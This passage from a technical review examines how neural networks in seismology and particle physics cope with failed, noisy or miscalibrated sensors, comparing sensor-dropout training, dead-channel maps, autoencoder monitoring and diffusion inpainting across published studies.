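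For GW191109, which overlapped scattered light, the number of components made little difference. An earlier analysis had assumed five, the new one found two, and the estimated masses and spins hardly changed. GW200129 is less settled. Some analyses found that its orbital plane wobbled, or precessed, which happens when the black holes' spins are tilted. Most of the evidence lies between 20 and 50 hertz, and the glitch lies between 30 and 60. Cheung and colleagues compare their results with earlier and parallel work:

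| Treatment of the glitch | Waveform model | Evidence for precession |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction using auxiliary sensors | NRSur7dq4 | Strong |
| Subtraction using auxiliary sensors | IMRPhenomXPHM | Strong |
| Subtraction using auxiliary sensors | SEOBNRv4PHM | None |
| Joint inference, wavelets | NRSur7dq4 | Weak |
| Joint inference, wavelets | IMRPhenomXPHM | Strong |
| Joint inference, Antiglitch model | NRSur7dq4 | Strong |

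The result depends on the glitch model when the NRSur7dq4 waveform is used, and on the waveform when the glitch is modelled with wavelets. Cheung and colleagues' two fits both reproduce the recorded strain within their uncertainties, so we cannot tell from the quality of the fit which one correctly separates the black holes' signal from the glitch.

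## Seismic and vibration networks: lost sensors and weak signals

A seismic network records the same earthquake at many places, so when one instrument fails, the others still have usable records. Operators must handle both failed sensors and small earthquakes that barely rise above the background noise. Neural networks now do much of the work of finding these small earthquakes, including at sites where companies inject fluid underground and may set off tremors.

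Losing a sensor removes its record without degrading the others, while noise makes every record it affects less informative. The two faults also change a neural network's input in different ways. Software often fills a missing channel with zeros, which may not have appeared in that channel during training, whereas noise alters the recorded values.

Seismologists usually give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. If P_signal and P_noise are the average powers of the signal and the noise, then

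SNR in dB = 10 log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

At 20 dB the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB their powers are equal. At −5 dB the noise has about 3.2 times the power of the signal.

Losing a sensor does more harm when the signal is weak. Suppose eight sensors record the same waveform, each with independent noise of the same strength. Averaging the eight records leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise power by eight, which raises the SNR by 9 dB. Averaging four raises it by 6 dB, so losing half the sensors lowers the SNR of the average by 3 dB. If each sensor has an SNR of 20 dB, the SNR of the average falls from 29 to 26 dB, which hardly matters. If each has an SNR of −5 dB, it falls from 4 to 1 dB, and a small earthquake may disappear into the noise.

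### Sensor-dropout

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested the two faults separately on 28,462 short recordings, or windows. Of these, 8,332 came from Hi-net, a Japanese network of seismometers, and 19,136 from vibration sensors on rotating machinery. The other 994 came from an optical fibre in a borehole at Utah FORGE, a geothermal research site. Laser light sent along the fibre is used to detect where the ground stretches or squeezes it, so the fibre works as thousands of sensors. Kurosawa reduced every window to eight channels of 256 samples. For the fibre, each channel combined the sensors in one range of depths. The task was to decide whether a window contained an event.

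The main network, CEPHALON, is deliberately redundant. A shared first stage passes information between channels, eight parallel "arms" process the result, and three output heads turn it into a score. The program averages over whichever arms and heads are working. Kurosawa compared it with three networks that lack this redundancy: a plain convolutional network, a temporal convolutional network designed for time series, and a small Transformer, which uses attention.

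All four networks trained with sensor-dropout, a form of data augmentation that sets each channel to zero with probability 0.2 in each training window, independently of the others, but always keeps at least one. On average, it blanks 1.6 of the eight channels. About 17% of windows lose no channels, about 6% lose four or more, and about one in 12,000 loses seven. Particle physicists similarly train models on simulated dead wires.

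Kurosawa measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen window with an event higher than a randomly chosen window without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Network | Sensor-dropout in training | No sensors lost | Four lost | Seven lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | No | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
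| Redundant | Yes | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Plain convolutional | Yes | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional | Yes | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

With four sensors lost, training with sensor dropout raised the redundant network's AUC from 0.741 to 0.982. The surviving channels held the same information in both cases, so most of the drop in AUC without sensor dropout occurred because the network had not been trained on zeroed channels, rather than because data were missing. Both convolutional networks did slightly better than the redundant one with four sensors lost, and much better with seven. The redundant network's spare arms and heads cannot replace missing measurements, but they do protect against failures inside the network, whose AUC was still 0.997 with only one arm working.

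### Training recipe or architecture?

Under added noise, the redundant network did far better than the others. A dash marks a combination for which Kurosawa gives no figure.

| Network | Sensor-dropout in training | 0 dB | −2.5 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.899 |
| Redundant, one arm and one head active | Yes | about 0.96 | – | 0.853 |
| Redundant | No | 0.808 | – | 0.603 |
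| Plain convolutional | Yes | about 0.93 | 0.572 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional | Yes | about 0.82 | 0.532 | 0.502 |
| Transformer | Yes | about 0.89 | 0.805 | 0.698 |

At −5 dB, training without sensor-dropout lowered the redundant network's AUC by 0.30, while switching off its redundancy lowered it by only 0.05. Kurosawa concludes that resistance to noise comes mainly from the training recipe and secondarily from redundancy.

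That is a fair reading of the results for this one network, but the other networks used the same sensor-dropout and the convolutional ones still collapsed. At −5 dB, the gap between the redundant network and the plain convolutional one was 0.39, larger than the effect of sensor-dropout. At 0 dB, the gap was only about 0.04, while the effect of sensor-dropout was 0.16. So this network needed sensor-dropout to perform well in heavy noise, but sensor-dropout is not sufficient in general. Kurosawa acknowledges that the recipe seems to interact with the network's more expressive first stage, though no experiment tests that stage separately.

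Kurosawa's explanation is that a network trained with missing channels learns to spread its reliance across all the channels. The averaging example makes this plausible, since a network that used one channel would be working at −5 dB and one that used all eight at +4 dB. However, the convolutional networks had the same incentive. Kurosawa trained them only with sensor-dropout, so we can't tell whether it helped them against noise.

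The test of redundancy is also weaker than it looks, because Kurosawa switched off arms and heads in a network that was already trained, so the surviving arm had learned alongside seven others. Training a one-arm network from scratch would be a better test. The training methods also differed slightly. Only the redundant network trained with random arms and heads switched off, and with an extra objective that discouraged it from recognising which source a window came from. The noise results average over three draws of noise, but Kurosawa reports no repeated training runs.

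A benchmark from another field gives sensor-dropout more limited support. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as a tyre's temperature, from other sensors. The tests covered nine datasets and ten kinds of fault, each applied to one channel at a time. Faults raised an ordinary Transformer's error by 72% on average, and by 48% if it had been trained with sensor-dropout, which randomly blanks channels. But sensor-dropout also raised the error on clean data, so the Transformer trained with it had about 10% more error under faults than the ordinary one.

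The error of the model trained with blanked channels rose by only 3.4% when the operators knew which channel was faulty and could replace it with its average value from training. When they did not know, noise increased the model's error most, whereas a stuck sensor was the worst fault for the ordinary Transformer. Blanking channels seems to have prepared the model better for dead sensors than for noisy ones.

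Kurosawa found that sensor-dropout did not lower the score on clean data, but the clean task was too easy to reveal a drop, because the redundant network scored 1.000 with or without it. In another test, ten labelled fibre windows were enough to train a detector with an AUC of 0.89. Kurosawa had located each event by its maximum energy and used a quiet stretch of the same file as the example without an event, so loudness alone separated most of the pairs.

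### The added noise

Kurosawa's noise test may have preserved this difference in loudness because it scales the added noise to each window's own power. At −5 dB, for example, an event window with power 9 and a quiet window with power 1 receive noise with powers of about 28.5 and 3.2, for totals of about 37.5 and 4.2. The event window is still nine times as powerful, so a detector that measured only loudness would do as well as before. In the field, background noise does not become stronger because an earthquake is present. If both windows received noise with a power of 28.5, the totals would be 37.5 and 29.5, and loudness would distinguish them much less reliably.

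The fibre results are consistent with this concern. The redundant network's AUC on fibre windows was 0.893 at −5 dB and 0.907 at −10 dB, although the noise was more than three times as powerful in the second test. The fibre test set has only 150 windows, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the small rise could easily be chance. But a detector that had to find a weak signal should have done noticeably worse at −10 dB. The noise test therefore shows that sensor-dropout changed how the network responds to altered inputs, but it is much weaker evidence that sensor-dropout helps the network find small earthquakes.

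The overall scores may also partly reflect differences between the data sources. About two thirds of the test windows came from machinery and only 3.5% from the fibre. Events made up about 80% of the machinery windows but only 39% of the seismic ones. If the overall AUC pools all the windows, a detector that recognised only the source of each window would score about 0.70, compared with the redundant network's overall score of 0.738 at −10 dB.

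Kurosawa also tried pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, and the redundant network kept its advantage. But pink noise is synthetic, and Kurosawa says the most important next step is to test with recorded fibre noise. Real noise often reaches several sensors at once. If all eight sensors recorded identical noise, averaging them would give no gain, compared with 9 dB in the earlier example.

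*SPBench* (2026) compares models that clean up seismic data collected in the search for oil, gas or minerals. It correlates the models' ranking under the weakest interference with their ranking under the strongest, where 1 means the order stays the same. The correlation was 0.75 for random noise but only 0.42 for ground roll, a wave that travels along the surface and reaches neighbouring sensors in a regular pattern. One model fell from first place under weak ground roll to seventh under strong. A ranking based on random noise is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for a site with strong ground roll.

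Using recorded noise can make training more realistic. *Instantaneous tracking of earthquake growth with elastogravity signals* describes a network that estimates the size of large earthquakes from tiny changes in gravity that arrive before the seismic waves. Its training data combined simulated signals with noise recorded at real stations. The noise came from the same time interval at every station, which preserved any noise the stations shared. If a station had no data for that interval, its channel was set to zero. These real outages served the same purpose as sensor-dropout, with combinations of missing stations that had actually occurred.

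### Earthquake detectors on real networks

Kong, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO)*, tested sensor loss with real background noise. They used four networks of 8 to 12 seismometers that monitor hydraulic fracturing, the injection of fluid to crack rock. The models had to find the arrival times, or picks, of P waves and the slower S waves. PhaseNO combines the records from all stations, while the older models PhaseNet and EQTransformer process each station separately.

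With only one station as input, PhaseNO's recall (the share of the analysts' picks that it found) fell by 3% to 4% on a network with clear signals and by about 20% on a network with many weak signals. On the second network, recall levelled off only once PhaseNO had more than four stations. This agrees with the averaging example, in which losing sensors matters most when the signal is weak. Kurosawa's experiments could not show this interaction because they varied one fault at a time.

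Missing stations also caused false picks. On the network with clear signals, 58% of PhaseNO's P-wave picks matched the analysts' with nine stations, but only 22% with one. With several stations, the model can ignore a burst of energy that appears at only one of them. Some of the "false" picks came from real earthquakes that the analysts had missed. Kong and colleagues removed working stations and scored the model only on those that remained, so the figures leave out arrivals at the removed stations and the harm that a faulty station can do by sending bad data.

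The best evidence on real equipment failures comes from ocean-bottom stations, which usually have three seismometer channels and a hydrophone. *PickBlue* (Bornstein, Lange and colleagues, 2023) collected 109,210 records from 355 of these stations. Equipment malfunctions had left about a quarter of the records without one or two of the seismometer channels. The team filled the missing channels with zeros and trained versions of EQTransformer and PhaseNet on the resulting data.

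Only EQTransformer was also trained with artificial faults, which included dropping one or two channels with probability 0.3, inserting gaps with probability 0.2 and adding Gaussian noise with probability 0.5. PhaseNet still did slightly better overall, with an average P-wave error of 0.23 seconds against 0.32 for EQTransformer. The team also tested versions without the hydrophone. EQTransformer did much worse than PhaseNet in two deployments where this left only one horizontal channel.

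Artificial faults in training did not close the gap between the two designs, much as sensor-dropout was not enough to fix Kurosawa's convolutional networks. Neither result shows that the faults were useless. Bornstein and colleagues did not train EQTransformer without artificial faults, and PhaseNet had also learned from thousands of records with channels that were actually missing.

Unfamiliar recording conditions did more harm than a missing channel. Without the hydrophone, the typical P-wave error rose by 37% for EQTransformer and barely changed for PhaseNet. For versions trained only on land, which also lacked the hydrophone, the error was three to seven times as large for EQTransformer and five to eleven times as large for PhaseNet. Records from the sea floor contain echoes in the water, ship noise and whale song, which a model would not learn about from land stations.

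Another approach is to give the model information about the quality of its data. *Data Quality Aware Deep Learning for Reliable Seismic Event Detection* (2025) scores the quality of each record from the Southern California Seismic Network, based on its SNR and how much of it consists of glitches or clipped peaks. The model receives this score as an extra input, and training gives more weight to higher-quality records. Sensor-dropout, by contrast, deliberately degrades the training data.

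Average precision summarises how many of a detector's alarms are correct as its threshold changes. It was 0.989 overall and above 0.999 on the best records, but only 0.592 on the worst tenth of records. The paper describes this as robust performance across levels of degradation, which seems generous. However, records without an earthquake tend to have a low SNR, so the worst tenth may contain few events, and that alone would lower average precision. With only a single quality score, we can't tell whether noise, glitches or clipping did the most harm.

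When there is only one station, removing the noise may be the best option. NASA's InSight mission had a single working seismometer on Mars, so analysts could not check a weak marsquake against a second station. *Revisiting Martian seismicity with deep learning-based denoising* (2024) found that a neural network removed noise from strong signals about as well as a carefully tuned frequency filter. For weak signals, the network was clearly better at recovering the waveform and amplitude and at finding arrival times.

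## Particle detectors: dead and noisy channels

A particle detector can have thousands or even millions of channels, so a few are nearly always dead or noisy. Many are deep inside the detector, where nobody can repair them during a run.

A liquid-argon time projection chamber is a large tank of liquid argon with an electric field across it. A charged particle frees electrons from the argon along its path, and the field pulls them towards planes of parallel wires. Each wire records how much charge arrives and when, so each plane produces an image with wire number on one axis and time on the other. Most of these detectors have three planes with wires at different angles, and software combines the three views to reconstruct the track in three dimensions. The electrons drift past the first two planes, inducing a current in their wires, and end on the third, called the collection plane.

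MicroBooNE, a neutrino detector of this type at Fermilab, had 862 unusable channels, about 10% of the total. *Using Deep Learning Techniques to Search for the MiniBooNE Low Energy Excess* (Moon, 2020) lists noise and dead wires as a drawback of the design. Each dead wire leaves a blind stripe in one of the three views. If every plane lost 10% of its wires at random, only 73% of the points in the tank would be visible in all three views (0.9³), but 97% would be visible in at least two, which is enough to locate a point.

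A calorimeter measures a particle's energy by absorbing the particle. The electromagnetic calorimeter of CMS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), consists of lead-tungstate crystals 23 centimetres deep, with front faces of about 2.2 by 2.2 centimetres in its central section. An incoming electron or photon starts a shower of secondary particles, which make the crystals glow, and sensors convert the light to an electrical signal.

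### How a gap biases the energy

The simplest energy estimate adds up the signals from all channels and multiplies the total by a constant. A dead channel adds nothing, so the estimate comes out too low, by an amount that depends on where the particle hit. Maidannyk, Couderc and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction of overlapping electromagnetic showers in calorimeters using Transformers*, simulated electrons of 100 GeV hitting the central crystal of a 5 × 5 block. That crystal received about 78 GeV on average, its eight neighbours shared 16 GeV, and the outer 16 crystals shared 3 GeV. If the central crystal were dead, the block would record only 19 GeV. A dead neighbour would lower the total by about 2 GeV.

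A larger constant can't fix this. Suppose half of all showers lose 20% of their signal and the other half lose nothing. Raising the constant by 11% corrects the average, but the damaged showers are still 11% too low and the intact ones are 11% too high. In liquid argon the loss also depends on energy, because energetic showers spread over more wires and are more likely to cross a dead one.

Dead channels can remove events from an analysis. *Experimental and Phenomenological Investigations of the MiniBooNE Anomaly* (Kamp, 2023) shows a MicroBooNE event whose shower crossed dead wires in the collection plane. The energy estimates for the event then disagreed, and it failed a consistency test.

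A noisy channel causes the opposite error by adding energy that no particle deposited. Operators often mask such a channel, which turns it into a dead one with a known position.

### Finding the fault

Bad channels have to be found before they can be masked or corrected for. CMS monitors its electromagnetic calorimeter with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Each image is a map of how many hits each part of the calorimeter recorded in a short interval. The network trains only on maps from periods that experts judged to be good, so it learns to rebuild normal patterns, and CMS doesn't need a catalogue of every possible failure. When part of the detector dies or becomes noisy, the rebuilt map still looks roughly normal there, so the fault shows up as a difference between the original and rebuilt maps.

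Let x be the number of hits in a tower (a block of 5 × 5 crystals) and x̂ the number in the rebuilt map. The reconstruction error is

error = (x − x̂)²

CMS corrects this error for position and time. The position correction is necessary because some parts of the calorimeter record many more hits than others. Suppose a quiet tower normally records 100 hits and a busy one 400, and that the autoencoder rebuilds these averages exactly. Random fluctuations are about 10 hits in the quiet tower and 20 in the busy one, so the typical squared errors are 100 and 400. If the quiet tower then loses a fifth of its hits, its squared error is 400, the same as for a healthy busy tower. Dividing each squared error by the tower's average number of hits gives 4 for the damaged tower and 1 for a healthy one, so a single threshold can work for the whole detector.

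Real faults usually last longer than random fluctuations, so the time correction multiplies the corrected errors from successive intervals. An error of 4 in three successive intervals gives 64, while a single fluctuation of 10 between two ordinary values of 1 gives only 10. However, an alarm takes longer, and a fault that lasts only one interval may go unnoticed.

The monitoring needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. The central part of the calorimeter has 2,448 towers, and CMS divides its data into intervals of about 23 seconds, so checking every tower in every interval would take about nine million checks over a full day of collisions. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check would produce about nine false alarms a day. CMS tested the system on faults found in data from 2018 and 2022 and reported a very low false discovery rate (the share of alarms that are false). At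 the start of the LHC's third run in 2022, CMS added the autoencoder to its live monitoring, where it found problems that the existing checks had missed.

An autoencoder detects differences from its training data, which are not always faults. If a tower was dead throughout the training period, its empty readings look normal and raise no alarm, while a harmless change in the beam could raise one. An alarm also does not repair the data.

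### Giving the network a map of dead wires

Once operators know which wires are dead, they can pass that information to the network that estimates the energy. Carloni, Kamp and colleagues tested this in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Shower Energy Prediction in Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers* (2021), using 600,000 simulated electron showers of up to 1,000 MeV. Each shower had three images of 768 × 768 pixels, one for each wire plane. They switched off 10% of the wires in each plane, in groups, to imitate failures of the chips that read out neighbouring wires. Most groups were fewer than 20 wires wide, and none was wider than 70.

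The map consisted of three more images, with a 1 for each dead wire and a 0 for each working one. Carloni and colleagues trained two standard convolutional networks, Inception and ResNet, on intact images, on damaged images, and on damaged images with the map. They also tested the networks trained with the map after setting every value in it to 0. The table gives the error that 68% of the showers stayed within when the networks were tested on damaged images.

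| Training images | Map in training | Map in testing | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | None | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Damaged | None | None | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Damaged | Correct | Correct | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Damaged | Correct | All zeros | 12.3% | 7.9% |

(The paper gives the two networks identical results in the first row on this and two other measures, so one entry may be a copying error.)

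Training on damaged images produced most of the improvement, cutting the Inception network's error from 13.3% to 3.9% without any map. A network can partly infer the missing charge from the length and width of a shower, or from a sudden break in it. The map reduced the error further, by about a fifth for Inception and a third for ResNet.

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to use such a network. The map of zeros in this test gives the network false information, because it marks every dead wire as working, although Carloni and colleagues describe it as testing without the information. Both networks had learned to rely on the map. They underestimated the energy by more than 20% in about 15% to 17% of showers, and did much worse than networks that had never had a map. A real map would rarely be this wrong, since operators would know about most of the dead wires and miss only recent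 failures. Still, the result is a strong reason to keep the map up to date. Blanking the map at random during training, much as sensor-dropout blanks seismic channels, could also help the network learn to work without it.

For comparison, the team fitted a simple multiple of the total charge to the same damaged data. Its errors were below 8.9% in 68% of cases and below 53% in 95% of cases. For the networks with a correct map, the 95% limit was between 14% and 19%. But the simple method used only the collection plane, while the networks used all three planes. A shower that crosses dead wires in one plane may be complete in another, so part of the networks' advantage comes from having more data. A sum that used the least damaged plane would have been a fairer comparison.

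The simple method was very accurate for the third of showers that missed every dead wire in the collection plane. Over the whole damaged set, it estimated the energy of 18.4% of showers to within 0.5% of the true value, compared with about 16% for the networks. The networks had a slight tendency to correct for damage that wasn't there. On images without dead wires, the networks trained with the map overestimated the energy of about 70% of showers, although the errors were small.

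### Dead wires at random positions

Training on damaged images also matters earlier in the analysis. *Enhanced Ionization Charge Identification in the Short-Baseline Neutrino Program Neutrino Detectors* (Abratenko, Abrego-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to mark which parts of a wire-plane image contain real signals. Later software measures charge only in the marked regions. The networks process data from two liquid-argon detectors at Fermilab, SBND and ICARUS.

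Each network receives a filtered image from one wire plane and two more images that mark where that plane's signals coincide with signals in other planes. For data augmentation, the team masked a band of wires at a random position in the training images. The band's width averaged 10 wires, with a standard deviation of 5. Because the band moved, the networks had to learn what dead wires look like in general instead of memorising their positions.

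The team compared two networks, one trained with this augmentation and one without, on a simulated SBND event containing a band of dead wires. The network trained with masked wires ignored the band. The other marked signals inside it, where the wires had recorded nothing, so any charge measured there would have been meaningless. Its output outside the band remained reasonable. The example is clear, but it is only one event, and the paper does not report how often such false signals occur.

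The networks did not need special training for more gradual changes. When the team raised the simulated noise in ICARUS by 20%, the older threshold method lost 7% on a combined measure of efficiency and purity in one plane. A network trained only on normal conditions was unaffected. Abratenko and colleagues suggest that the images of coincident signals help, because a real track appears in several planes at once, and note that the normal training data already contained a wide range of signals. Neither explanation applies to dead wires, which produce a sharp-edged empty band unlike anything in undamaged images.

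The right response to a dead wire depends on the task. Carloni and colleagues wanted their networks to compensate for the missing charge, while Abratenko and colleagues wanted theirs to leave the gap unfilled. If the signal-finding step added charge in the gap, a later energy estimate that also compensated for the gap would count the missing charge twice.

Both studies relied mainly on simulation, since nobody knows the true charge in a real event. The Fermilab team also checked its method on real data by comparing the charge that different planes measured for the same cosmic-ray particles in SBND. Agreement between the planes was about the same with the new method as with the old one. This supports the method's general accuracy but provides little evidence about dead regions, because the comparison used only particles that the software had reconstructed in all three planes. SBND and ICARUS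 now use the networks in their normal data processing.

### Miscalibrated and noisy cells

A channel can also keep working but report the wrong value. Akchurin, Cowden and colleagues studied this in a simulated copper and silicon calorimeter with 187,500 cells (*Perspectives on the Calibration of CNN Energy Reconstruction in Highly Granular Calorimeters*, 2021). A calorimeter built this way for a full LHC experiment would have about 65 million cells, too many to calibrate one by one with traditional methods. The team therefore asked whether they could leave the cells uncorrected and adjust only the network's final energy estimate.

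They changed the energy E in each cell to

E′ = C·E + b + ε

where C is a calibration error, b is an offset shared by all cells, and ε is random noise. Readings below 0.6 MeV then became zero, as they would in a real detector that discards small signals. The team tried calibration errors of up to 30%, offsets of 0.15 MeV in either direction, and noise of up to 1.5 MeV.

The network's average estimate remained a linear function of the true energy under all these conditions, even up to 500 GeV, although the training data stopped at 125 GeV. Physicists could therefore correct the estimate with one factor and one added constant, both measured with a beam of known energy. Noise and offsets changed the linear relationship more than calibration errors did.

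The 0.6 MeV cut-off explains much of this. Calibration errors that are as often too high as too low mostly cancel when a shower spreads over many cells, and they leave empty cells at zero. Noise that never exceeds 0.5 MeV also leaves empty cells at zero, because it stays below the cut-off. But if noise with the study's distribution reaches 1 MeV, about 10% of empty cells pass the cut-off and read about 0.74 MeV on average. Across 187,500 cells, this adds about 14 GeV of false signal to every event. The true signal is only a small fraction of the particle's energy, so the network's estimate can be far too high.

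Calibration errors mattered more for the spread of the estimates, and applying the same correction to every event cannot reduce that spread. Akchurin and colleagues also warn that other networks may not respond linearly. In their simulation, the size of the faults did not depend on depth in the calorimeter, whereas radiation damage usually varies with depth (see the next section).

Carloni and colleagues ran a similar test on their liquid-argon networks. When they lowered or raised all charges by 10%, the networks' estimates shifted by nearly the same amount as the simple sum. In principle, a network could learn to detect that a shower is too long for its charge, but nothing in these networks' training had required this. Random gain errors of about 10% on each wire raised the Inception network's 68% error from 3.2% to 11.5%, and the simple sum's from 10.1% to 16.5%. The increase for the simple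 sum is surprisingly large, because independent errors of 10% would change the sum by only about 2% if a shower's charge were shared equally among 25 wires.

### Filling the gap from the surroundings

In a calorimeter, the energy around a dead crystal contains some information about the energy that the crystal missed. Maidannyk and colleagues tested how well a transformer can use it. They simulated photons of 1 to 100 GeV in a section of the CMS calorimeter measuring 85 × 30 crystals. Their network, ClusTEX, works as follows:

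1. The program finds every crystal with more than 0.5 GeV and takes the strongest as the centre of a group.
2. It cuts out a window of 7 × 7 crystals around the centre and around each other candidate within three crystals of it in either direction. Together the windows cover up to 13 × 13 crystals.
3. The network receives each window with its position in the group and its position in the whole detector.
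4. Attention layers compare the windows, and the network estimates the energy and impact point of each photon.

On an undamaged detector, ClusTEX was only slightly more accurate than the standard CMS method for single photons, with a typical energy error of 0.55 GeV against 0.59 GeV. For two photons less than three crystals apart, the error was 0.87 GeV with ClusTEX and 6.24 GeV with the standard method. ClusTEX also produced far fewer false clusters from noise. Readout noise alone should push about 3.5 of the 2,550 crystals above 0.5 GeV in each event. The standard method produced about three false clusters per event, while ClusTEX produced 73 in 100,000 events.

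The team then disabled 1% of the crystals and one 5 × 5 tower, which matches a unit of the readout electronics. ClusTEX recovered part of the missing energy, and its estimates stayed closer to the true energies than those of the standard method or an older type of network.

However, the same crystals were dead in training and in testing. ClusTEX received each window's position in the detector, so it could learn the effect of each dead crystal individually, and in practice its weights contained the map of dead channels. The test is therefore relevant to experiments that retrain their network whenever the list of dead channels changes. It doesn't show what would happen if another crystal died after training, and the result with the false wire map suggests that the network might do badly.

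The amount of energy that reaches working crystals also limits recovery. If a 100 GeV electron hits the centre of a dead crystal, the rest of the 5 × 5 block records about 19 GeV, and the network has to infer the total from that. Scaling 19 GeV up to 100 GeV multiplies any error in the measurement by more than five. If the electron hits the centre of a dead tower, only about 3 GeV falls outside the tower, and its energy is nearly impossible to recover with any network.

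### Many possible fills

When the readings around a gap leave the missing energy uncertain, a single best guess hides that uncertainty. In *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, Raj and Esha (2026) instead generated 50 possible fills for each gap and checked whether the spread among them was realistic.

They worked with simulated collisions of gold nuclei in sPHENIX, an experiment at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Each collision appears as an image of 24 × 64 towers. They used a diffusion model that other researchers had trained on about 600,000 simulated events for each of two classes of collision. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new, realistic image in many small steps, here 8,000.

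To fill a gap, the program has to steer this process towards images that agree with the working towers. The method that did best, DDNM, does this with one extra operation. At each step, the model estimates the final clean image x̂. The program keeps this estimate in the dead region and replaces it with the measured values y everywhere else:

x̂′ = M·y + (1 − M)·x̂

Here M is 1 for a working tower and 0 for a dead one. The next step starts from the corrected image, so the fill gradually adjusts to its surroundings. A different random start gives a different fill. Handling a new gap requires changing M but not retraining the model.

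Raj and Esha tested four such methods on 1,000 images with a dead block of 8 × 8 towers. Let T be the true average energy in the block, m the average over the 50 fills, and s the standard deviation of the fills. They computed

z = (T − m) / s

for each image. If the fills are realistic, z should average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. An average below 0 means that the fills contain too much energy, and a standard deviation above 1 means that their spread is too small. A related check counts how often the true energy lies within a stated interval, which for a 90% interval should be 90% of the time. Another ranks the true value of each dead tower among its 50 fills, and every rank should be equally common.

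They also plotted the true energy T against the average fill m, which should give a line with a slope of 1. The reverse plot, m against T, should have a slope below 1, because only part of the variation in the missing energy is predictable from the surroundings. A higher slope on the reverse plot is therefore not necessarily better. The gradient-guided method had the highest slope there, 0.83 against 0.61 for DDNM, but its slope on the first plot was only 0.76, which means its average fills varied too much from event to event.

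| Method | Average z | Standard deviation of z | Slope of T against m | Time for 50 fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided | 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 212 s |
| DDRM | −0.36 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 66 s |
| RePaint | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 663 s |
| DDNM | 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 66 s |

DDRM's fills varied the least, which a user could mistake for precision. If its z values follow a bell curve, a stated 90% interval would contain the true energy only about 80% of the time. The black-hole mass estimates from data with glitches had the same problem, with narrow intervals around wrong values. DDRM has a setting for how much randomness it adds, and values below the default gave better results.

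Filling the gap with the average of the working towers, the simplest alternative, underestimated the energy and gave no uncertainty. DDNM's results also held up for gaps from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 towers and for collisions that produced fewer particles, with the standard deviation of z between 0.97 and 1.06 in all these tests. However, DDNM takes 66 seconds per event, so a million events would take about two years.

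The "true" images in this study came from the same diffusion model that filled the gaps. Raj and Esha chose this so that any failure must come from the filling method and not from a poor model of the data. The tests therefore show that DDNM gives correct results if the model is correct, but they do not test the model itself, which was trained on simulated collisions that may differ from real ones.

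Even with a correct model, good average results can hide failures on rare events. If a narrow jet of energetic particles falls entirely inside the gap, the surrounding data may contain no trace of it, so nearly all the fills will show ordinary background. Those fills are reasonable across all collisions but wrong for the event that a search for rare jets most needs to get right. For such a search, discarding events with a large gap near the region of interest may be safer than filling it.

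### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most in what they need to know about a fault beforehand.

| Method | Needed before use | If another channel dies |
|---|---|---|
| CMS autoencoder | Examples of good data | Can raise an alarm but does not repair the data |
| Training with random dead wires | The typical form of the fault | Should still work if the new gap resembles those in training |
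| Training with a map of dead wires | The typical form of the fault and the current positions | Needs an updated map |
| ClusTEX, as tested | The exact positions, during training | Probably needs retraining |
| Diffusion inpainting | A model of healthy data and the current positions | Needs an updated map but no retraining |

More knowledge gives better results as long as it is correct. In the liquid-argon study, the map lowered the Inception network's error from 3.9% to 3.1%, but a false map raised it to 12.3%. For that network, a map that was either completely right or completely false would have to be false for less than about 8% of showers to give a lower average error than no map. (This treats the 68% errors as if they were averages, so it is only a rough guide.)

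Diffusion inpainting also depends on the map. If a newly dead tower is missing from the map, the program treats its zero as a real measurement and makes the values it fills in nearby agree with that zero. An autoencoder can shorten the delay between a failure and the next map update. For data recorded before the update, a network trained with random dead wires and no map is safer.

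## Pixel sensors at a collider: readout noise and radiation damage

Radiation gradually damages the silicon sensors closest to a collider's beam, so a network trained on data from a new sensor can go out of date even if no channel fails. This is harder to manage than a dead wire, which operators can put on a list.

These sensors form the pixel detector at the centre of experiments such as CMS. Bunches of protons cross inside it 40 million times a second, and the pixels produce far more data than the cables can carry. The trigger, the system that picks which collisions to keep, therefore has to work without pixel data. The smartpixels project, run by Fermilab and a group of US universities, aims to discard uninteresting data inside the sensor's readout chip. *Smart pixel sensors* (Yoo, Dickinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a small neural network designed to do this by rejecting particles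 with low transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). Most of these particles come from low-energy processes that physicists do not need.

### Momentum from the shape of a charge cluster

A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle into a curve, and the curve is tighter if the transverse momentum is low. With the momentum p_T in GeV, the field B in tesla and the radius R in metres,

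R = p_T / (0.3 B)

In the 3.8-tesla field of CMS, a particle with 0.2 GeV follows a circle of radius about 17.5 centimetres. When it reaches a sensor 3 centimetres from the beam, its path leans by about 5 degrees, so it moves about 8.6 micrometres sideways while crossing 100 micrometres of silicon. A particle with 2 GeV moves only 0.9 micrometres. Both shifts are smaller than the simulated pixels, which are 12.5 micrometres wide in this direction, so the network has to use how the charge divides between neighbouring pixels.

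The crossing angle also depends on where the particle hits the sensor. The sensors are flat and 16 millimetres wide, so even a straight track near the edge crosses at about 15 degrees and moves 27 micrometres sideways. Without the hit position as an input, the network could not distinguish the effect of position from that of momentum.

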